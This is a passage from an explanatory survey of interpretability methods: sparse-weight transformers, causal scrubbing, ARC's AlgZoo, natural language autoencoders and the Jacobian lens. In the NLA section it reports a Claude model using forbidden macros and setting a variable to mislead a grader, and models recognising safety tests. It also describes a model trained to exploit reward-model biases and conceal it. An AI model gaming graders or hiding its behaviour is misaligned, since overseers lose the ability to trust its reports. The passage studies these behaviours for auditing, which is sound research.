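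DISCOVER describes how activations are organised, but not how the network produces them. Researchers also have to choose the roles themselves, which is fairly easy for grammar and arithmetic but would be much harder for a model of an unfamiliar scientific domain. Soulos and colleagues had built a version in 2020 that finds its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues used the supervised version to study how networks store structure that people already understand.

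## Networks trained to be readable: weight-sparse transformers

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders try to untangle a network after training, but they leave out part of what it computes. Researchers can also change the training to make the network less tangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this by forcing almost all of a transformer's weights to be zero. A neuron with only a few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated computations, and a person can follow each connection.

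### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, to predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They started with dense weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

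Reading code requires keeping track of its state, such as whether a quotation is still open, how deeply lists are nested, and whether a variable holds text or a set. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the network has to choose between two possible next tokens, and many of these tasks depend on such state.

For each task, they pruned the network to find the smallest circuit that could still do it. The circuit's nodes are single neurons or single channels (individual numbers that a layer reads or writes), and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. An algorithm looked for the set of nodes that minimises

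task loss + k × number of nodes kept

where k sets the price of each node. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token, since e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86. The algorithm replaced every discarded node with its average activation over the training data, a method called mean ablation. If the network still does the task, the remaining circuit is sufficient for it. Gao and colleagues also deleted the circuit and kept everything else. Performance collapsed, so the circuit was necessary too.

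### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its main work happens in two neurons of the first block and one attention head much later. To match tokens, the head multiplies a number from the current token (the query) by one from each earlier token (the key). The information it then copies is the value. The circuit works as follows:

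1. One neuron detects quotation marks. It produces a positive signal for an opening mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron classifies the mark. Its signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. The attention head uses the detector's signal as its key. The query is practically constant, so the head finds the opening mark however many tokens have come in between.
4. The head copies the classifier's signal to the last token. A positive signal raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative one raises the probability of a single mark.

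The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in this circuit. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that someone could have found the mechanism without first choosing a task. They also checked what the nodes do in ordinary code. One node is positive inside double-quoted text, negative inside single-quoted text and near zero elsewhere, but not every node keeps a single meaning.

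### An average where one expects a count

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, rather than counting the open brackets as a programmer would. A later attention head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list that starts with two open brackets has an average of 2/10 = 0.2 after ten tokens, so the network correctly closes both. After 20 tokens the average is 0.1, and the network closes only one. The network can also close too many brackets. If a comment before a flat list contains a stray open bracket, there are two open brackets in, for example, 12 tokens. The average is then 0.17, so the network closes two brackets instead of one.

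Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then got the network to make them. This is better evidence for their explanation than the pruning test, because the explanation had to be right about inputs that weren't used to find it. The mistakes are also a small example of the problem with the taxi networks. The network's representation of nesting depth is easy to read, but it is a shortcut that matches the true depth only in typical code.

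The bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other parts with another 1,217 edges. In all, they interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

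### Smaller circuits at a high price

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. They pruned both in the same way, and the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

In 2022, researchers traced how GPT-2, an ordinary model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary. Their circuit included more than two dozen attention heads, while the quotation circuit needs only one channel each for the query, key and value of a single head. Closing a quotation mark is an easier task, since it requires only one fact about the earlier text. But the older explanation was also less detailed, because it treated whole heads as units and didn't show what happens inside them.

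In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read, but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and training has more freedom in where to put them. They have not kept networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge in 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses larger networks, with about 416 million weights, to predict steps in machine-checked proofs. But at most 90% of their weights are zero, which leaves about 42 million nonzero weights in the sparsest network.

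A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as an equally capable dense one. Graphics chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these circuits can't process scattered nonzero weights efficiently. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, so they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. In a forum post introducing the paper, Leo Gao describes a more modest goal, a fully interpreted model about as capable as GPT-3, which he thinks could help develop a general theory of cognition.

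### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

The extra compute that sparse models need would matter less if a sparse model could explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one and connected them with bridges, which translate activations from one model to the other before each attention layer and perceptron. Training rewarded accurate predictions even when the computation began in one model and finished in the other.

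They then gave the dense model text containing an opening double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark to "single" and sent this change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second edit, intended to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" like one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect.

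These edits show that the dense model stores related information where the bridge can reach it. They don't show that the dense model computes or uses this information by the same steps as the sparse model. The researchers call the results preliminary. They suggest that a bridged model could focus on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal, which would take much less work than explaining everything.

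### Stricter tests of a circuit

A circuit can pass the mean-ablation test and still misrepresent the network. For example, a network might close a string with a double quotation mark when a score is positive and a single one when it is negative. Suppose the proposed circuit adds 1 to the score after a double opening mark and −1 after a single one, while a part outside the circuit adds 3 or −3. If both marks are equally common, the outside part's average contribution is zero. Mean ablation replaces its contribution with that average, so the circuit still gives the right answers and the test doesn't reveal that most of the score came from outside it.

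Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test. The researcher first states exactly what each part of the circuit represents and which parts of the network don't matter. This implies two kinds of replacement that should leave performance unchanged:

- If two inputs agree on the fact that a node supposedly represents, the node's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. For example, the classifier's signal for one double mark should work for any other double mark.
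- The activations of supposedly irrelevant parts can come from any randomly chosen input.

The test makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis allows. In the example above, the outside part would now add 3 or −3 at random. Half the texts with a double mark would score 1 − 3 = −2, and the network would close them wrongly.

Gao and colleagues would have caught this error by deleting the circuit, because the part of the network outside it would have kept giving the right answers. But they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, randomly replacing irrelevant parts was by itself a much harder test to pass than mean ablation. They also tried reducing each node to two possible values, which should work if a node only records whether something is true. It worked for some tasks but not others.

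They still prefer mean ablation to activation patching between paired prompts, because patching can miss more of the circuit. In one task, the network has to track the type of a variable, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching between them never changes the name, so it doesn't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

### A pruned circuit the network doesn't use

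*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than dense ones, and the sparse models' circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found several signs that pruning can create a mechanism rather than uncover one.

In the most striking result, pruning found a small circuit for a meaningless task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran", the pruned network had to produce "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A circuit of only about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes, so the circuit for the meaningless task was only about three times as large.

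Some parts also changed roles during pruning. In the original model, one attention head attended to the name earlier in the sentence. In the pruned model, that head attended equally to every token, and the model got the right answer only because the remaining value channels were close to zero except on names.

Drori also used a simplified version of the indirect-object task, with sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The second rule always fails when both names have the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in such cases, so it can't have relied on that rule. Yet many of the 77 pruning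 runs that met the target produced a circuit that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

A reply to Drori's post explains how this could happen. In a large network, the algorithm can delete parts whose removal itself pushes the output towards the right answer. The reply recommends deleting subsets of the irrelevant parts, chosen at random or to cause trouble, instead of deleting all of them at once.

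Drori mostly set discarded nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average, which Drori suspects is more faithful. With averages, even choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes, so part of the apparent simplicity may come from how the discarded nodes are set. Drori's results concern the pruning method and don't show that sparse training fails to make networks more readable.

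### Explaining one weight at a time

A later study avoided pruning altogether. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted single weights and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for where the weight mattered, such as near verbs of speech like "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and computed

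recovery = 1 − (remaining increase in loss) / (increase from deleting the weight everywhere)

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, so the recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply should recover little. If that leaves an increase of 0.009, the recovery is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9 (1 − 0.1), which is 0.8, above the required minimum of 0.75. The researchers also rejected rules that applied to more than half the text and retested the others on ten new samples.

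| Model | Share of sampled nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they share an architecture and training data. It suggests that sparse training makes individual weights more readable. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights sampled still lack a reliable rule, and a rule describes only where a weight matters, not what it contributes there.

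Sparse weights may not help every kind of network. In one set of image models, the sparse versions had circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections, but their neurons were no more selective than those of dense models.

### Full understanding of very small networks

Gao and colleagues explain single behaviours of networks with millions of nonzero weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set a much higher standard for explaining much smaller networks. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks with numbers. The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The networks for this task are recurrent, like the Sokoban player, and read one number at a time.

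The smallest that ARC discusses has ten weights and reads only two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. Its weights are close to those of a perfect version that ARC built by hand. Write the numbers as x and y. After reading both, the two neurons of the perfect version hold

ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y)

The score for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the reverse. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons' values are 2 and 0. The scores are then 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

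ARC counts such a description as a full understanding only if it also accounts for how well the trained network performs. It asks for a mechanistic estimate, which derives the network's accuracy from its weights instead of from running it on examples. For the ten-weight network, ARC worked out that all the errors come from two quantities that differ by about one part in 2,048. This implies one mistake in about 13,000 cases, very close to the measured rate.

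A full understanding should also need no more bits of information from the weights than training used to select the network. ARC's explanation needed 40 bits, which covered 14 yes-or-no facts about signs and sizes, four comparisons, and two near-equalities that took about 11 bits each. ARC thinks this plausibly meets the standard. A list of everything a deeper network does in every case would not, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

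ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, which finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons, and does the same task on ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC could explain five of its neurons approximately. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. After the network reads 2 and then 5, for example, the first neuron holds about 2 and the second about 3. ARC used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the hand-built network.

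Volunteers have since described more of the network, including neurons that also track the second-largest number and how long ago the largest appeared. One volunteer conceded that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards, which require controlling the errors in every approximation and deriving the accuracy from the weights. ARC's practical challenge is easier, since it requires only an estimate as good as the one from testing random sequences with the same amount of computation. That is still demanding, because 1,000 random sequences already give the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough.

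The bracket circuit shows that a researcher could learn a lot about a language model without meeting this standard. But large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers understanding its networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. ARC's partial success also offers some support for sparse training, because the five neurons it could explain have few strong connections, while most of the other 11 are densely connected.

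## Activations translated into sentences: natural language autoencoders

Sparse training makes circuits easier to follow, but researchers still have to work out what each neuron means, as they do with the features in a sparse autoencoder. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to turn an activation into a short text, and judged the text by how well another model could rebuild the activation from it.

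### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The software inserts the activation where the token's own list of numbers would go. The reconstructor receives only the text. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from, and a final calculation turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

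Let h be the original activation, z the text and R(z) the estimate. Training tries to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared error on each is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), its squared error on each is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1, so the FVE is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

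The reconstructor learns by comparing its estimate with the true activation. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it outputs words, which can't be adjusted slightly to reduce an error. Instead, it learns through reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it leads to a good reconstruction.

Starting with plain copies of the model worked poorly. The verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation from the middle of the network in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. Training both parts on these guesses gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for NLAs of three Claude models. The reconstructions therefore still miss at least a fifth of the variation in the activations,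 and each NLA reads only one layer.

### Why the text stays readable

The loss does not require readable text. A private code would work just as well if the reconstructor could decode it, and in some early runs without the initial training on Claude's guesses, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. That initial training now gives the verbalizer a readable style to start from, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from drifting too far from its initial word probabilities.

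The researchers also tested for a code hidden in readable text by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which we wouldn't expect if the information lay in the exact wording. The descriptions also couldn't copy the whole input, because they are shorter than 500 tokens and the training contexts were longer, though some do quote sentences from it. The quality of the writing declined steadily over training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a private code.

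### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should show how to change the model's behaviour. The researchers tested this on the carrot couplet that Lindsey and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude Opus 4.6 also ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

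They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description. The reconstructor then turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Opus's own activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, with Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

α sets the strength of the edit. Using the difference between the two reconstructions cancels any errors they share. When α was large enough, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may matter more at a different layer, or Opus may spread it over several tokens.

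Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the edit might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's descriptions and applied the resulting difference to Opus's activations, odd answers became more common, more so than with a random change. The researchers warn that Opus's behaviour on this prompt is brittle, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

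### Auditing Claude before release

Anthropic has used NLAs to investigate new models before release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model wrote in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

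The model's activations seemed to represent the user's native language incorrectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for the training data but left the answers untranslated. They searched the data and found such examples. This is a good example of reading part of a model's representation of its conversation, because the reading led to a correct prediction about the training data, which they could check without the NLA.

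Auditors also look for what a model represents but doesn't write. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to avoid macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and set a variable to indicate that it hadn't. The NLA described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader. Anthropic's safety report on the model, the *System Card* (2026), includes a section on such unspoken reasoning about graders. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers using NLAs found other apparent cases while training Claude Opus 4.8.

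A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested in 16% of runs of a destructive coding test, though it never said so. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations. A run counted if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed awareness of being tested, so a different sample size would give different percentages. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised it.

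These comparisons show that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. It might be a belief about being tested, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it might also be a representation of artificial-looking prompts. The measure also misses cases. On a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, it found awareness of being tested less often than Opus expressed it in writing.

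### Finding a planted motive

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden fault in a model and see whether an investigator can find it. Marks and colleagues devised the game used here, which dates from 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the chatbot to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

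Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the investigation to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models, not just notice the chocolate. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as a sparse autoencoder. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found a description that linked this to known biases of reward models.

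Earlier investigators had needed the training data to succeed. The NLA hadn't trained on the Oxford documents, but it started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already encoded some information about them. Its advantage also depended on which layer it read. Explanations from NLAs that read a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

Some of the advantage may come from the scoring. The researchers added a rule that credited evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules had undervalued it. Agents that could search the documents from the model's initial training often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help them. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of biases agents found.

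A success rate of 13% is low for a safety check. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). But someone investigating a real model would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

### Confabulation

NLAs often make false statements about the text the model was reading, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that wasn't in the input. For a passage on Korean history, another named a historical source that the passage didn't mention, though both concerned the Joseon dynasty. Many of the errors similarly get the theme right but the details wrong.

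*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (2026), a forum post, gives the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA as 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about named people or things, and 24% for specific details. Anthropic's researchers use several rules of thumb to filter the descriptions:

- They trust themes more than details.
- They give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims are more often true.
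- They check claims about the input against the input itself.
- They try to confirm anything important by another method, such as steering or a search of the training data.

The reconstructor helps only weakly in telling true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurts the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to judge single claims. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, although the researchers might have expected this difference to reduce it.

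*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved in NLAs retrained for three smaller open models. The researchers also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. The descriptions evidently still carried a lot of information, because a language model that saw only them could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

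The forum post shows that reconstruction depends little on whether an NLA's claims are true. Its writers trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one with initial training data in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although almost all of the second NLA's claims were false. The second may have scored so well partly because Claude usually still quoted the last words of the text correctly, since an NLA that learned only from the part of each guess about the final token reached 0.67. Even the normal NLA became less accurate, with the plausible share of its claims falling from 21% to 7.6%.

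Training removes useless text. In one experiment, Claude was instructed to add a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning eliminated the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it wasted space. But a false detail survives if it helps the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the NLA directly for accuracy near the end of training, using a language model to score each description's claims against the text. This substantially improved the claims' accuracy. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. This supervision can cover only claims about the text and what comes next, because nobody has a verified account of the model's reasoning to check other claims against.

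### Asking an activation a question

Activation oracles are a supervised counterpart to NLAs. They also take an activation as input, but they answer a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?" They learn from activations for which researchers already know the answer. For example, if a prompt told a model to talk about quantum mechanics, the oracle can learn to detect that subject in later activations.

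An oracle is convenient when the investigator has a specific question. But during the language-switching investigation, nobody would have known to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian, and asking might have biased an oracle toward "yes". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up, unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

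### Is a description an explanation?

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction test checks whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that first lists apologetic words the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and then interprets the activation as a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The reconstructor might need only the list. If so, replacing the interpretation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

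The rabbit experiment partly answers this objection, because an edit to the text changed what Opus wrote. Šekrst and Geld reply that the words still only need to point to the right region of activation space, and that the evidence about what happens there comes from steering the model. Their reply is fair, and it means that an NLA is most trustworthy for hypotheses that researchers can test in another way, as they did with the training data for the language switches. Researchers may have no such test for a hidden goal in a real model.

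Christiano and colleagues described the danger that a component that learns from human answers may learn to repeat what people would believe. Reinforcement learning on reconstruction removes this danger because it uses no human answers. An NLA can still be wrong about the model, because its reward favours any text from which the activation can be reconstructed.

If NLA descriptions explain behaviour, they should help someone predict how it would change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test of this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, and three of the original NLA researchers took part. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 attempts.

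They collected many examples of this kind and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Opus did no better with descriptions from an NLA than with the conversation alone, and activation oracles and sparse autoencoders didn't help either. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

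NLAs do better at recovering facts that a model holds but can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of the writers of English essays. It was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays, and the same was true for the age of bloggers and the period of old books. During training, however, scores for the period of a book and for methods of solving maths problems rose early and then declined, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

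Compute limits how much of a model's activity NLAs can describe. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond roughly that conversation length.

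## The part of its thinking a model can put into words: the J-space

An NLA writes a paragraph about each activation, which is slow and leaves room for invented details. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method called the Jacobian lens, which returns only a ranked list of words. It uses much less compute than an NLA because reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication and no second language model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) test it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and argue that the words name concepts the model is using to reason at that moment.

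### How the lens works

At the end of a transformer, a fixed table of weights, W_U, turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this table to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. It works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers may use a different direction for the same concept, and the logit lens then returns mostly fragments and noise.

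The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring what the later layers do to a small change. Let h be the residual stream at one layer and token, and let z be the stream at the end of the network, at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian, ∂z/∂h, is a table that shows how much each number in z changes when each number in h changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 stretches of ordinary text:

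J = average of ∂z / ∂h

Each layer has its own J. The reading of an activation is then

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before it produces an output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

Suppose the stream had only two numbers, and the final layer represented "spider" as (1, 0) and "ant" as (0, 1). Suppose also that a middle layer reversed the two numbers, and later layers swapped them back. For h = (0.2, 1) in the middle layer, the logit lens would rank "ant" first. The Jacobian lens would compute J h = (1, 0.2) and correctly rank "spider" first.

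The averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different texts. In a question about legs, a representation of a spider makes "eight" more likely, but across many texts its most consistent effect should be to make the word "spider" more likely.

Including later tokens matters too. In the paper's numerical tests, variants of the lens that measured effects on only the current token's output did just slightly better than the logit lens. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind illustrates why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads the name Michael Jordan, it retrieves the fact that he played basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

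A third method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. It predicts that output better than the other two methods do, but it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On one question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from a little over a third of the way through the network onward.

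### A small part of each activation

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a sum of enough of these directions could reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that need only a few:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

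Here vᵢ is the direction for token i and aᵢ is its strength. Usually, k is 25 or less. The J-space component of an activation is the closest sum of this kind, and the remainder lies outside the J-space. This decomposition resembles a sparse autoencoder's, except that its dictionary comes from the model's own vocabulary and weights.

The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The lens also worked only in some layers. In Sonnet 4.5, its readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, became meaningful about 38% of the way through, and at about 92% began to show the next output token instead. In one test, Claude copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2. The readings showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the output. The last layers showed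 only the next piece of the word Claude was copying.

The typical count of about 25 active words overstates how many separate ideas the J-space holds. When Claude had read only "shark", the first word of a list, the readings already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared at any one time, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) had suggested in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that several words might describe facets of one object or scene. Users of the lens therefore have to interpret the words as a group, because "whale" can appear when no whale is involved.

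### Changing a step in the reasoning

To test whether the model uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readings at intermediate layers, but not in the prompt or the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the "spider" and "ant" directions were present and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

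They repeated this on 50 questions with a known unspoken step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the answer that fit the replacement in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the unspoken step, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "eight", by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model used the step before it had computed the answer, so partial overlap between the "spider" and "eight" directions is probably not the only reason the "spider" swap worked. The evidence is less clear for some prompts in an open model, where Nanda's team found the two kinds of swap about equally effective.

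One representation can also serve several computations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) highlights an example in which replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers for the capital from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Chinese and the continent from Europe to Asia. In the full test, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions were only weakly present before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens does not match.

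Another experiment tested whether the small J-space component mattered more than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

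These results are good evidence that the lens finds something the model reasons with. They also show why the 10% figure is a poor measure of how much of a model's reasoning is readable, since a small share of the variance can have most of the effect.

### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next suppressed the most active contents of the J-space by removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would disrupt the model's reasoning rather than its choice of next word.

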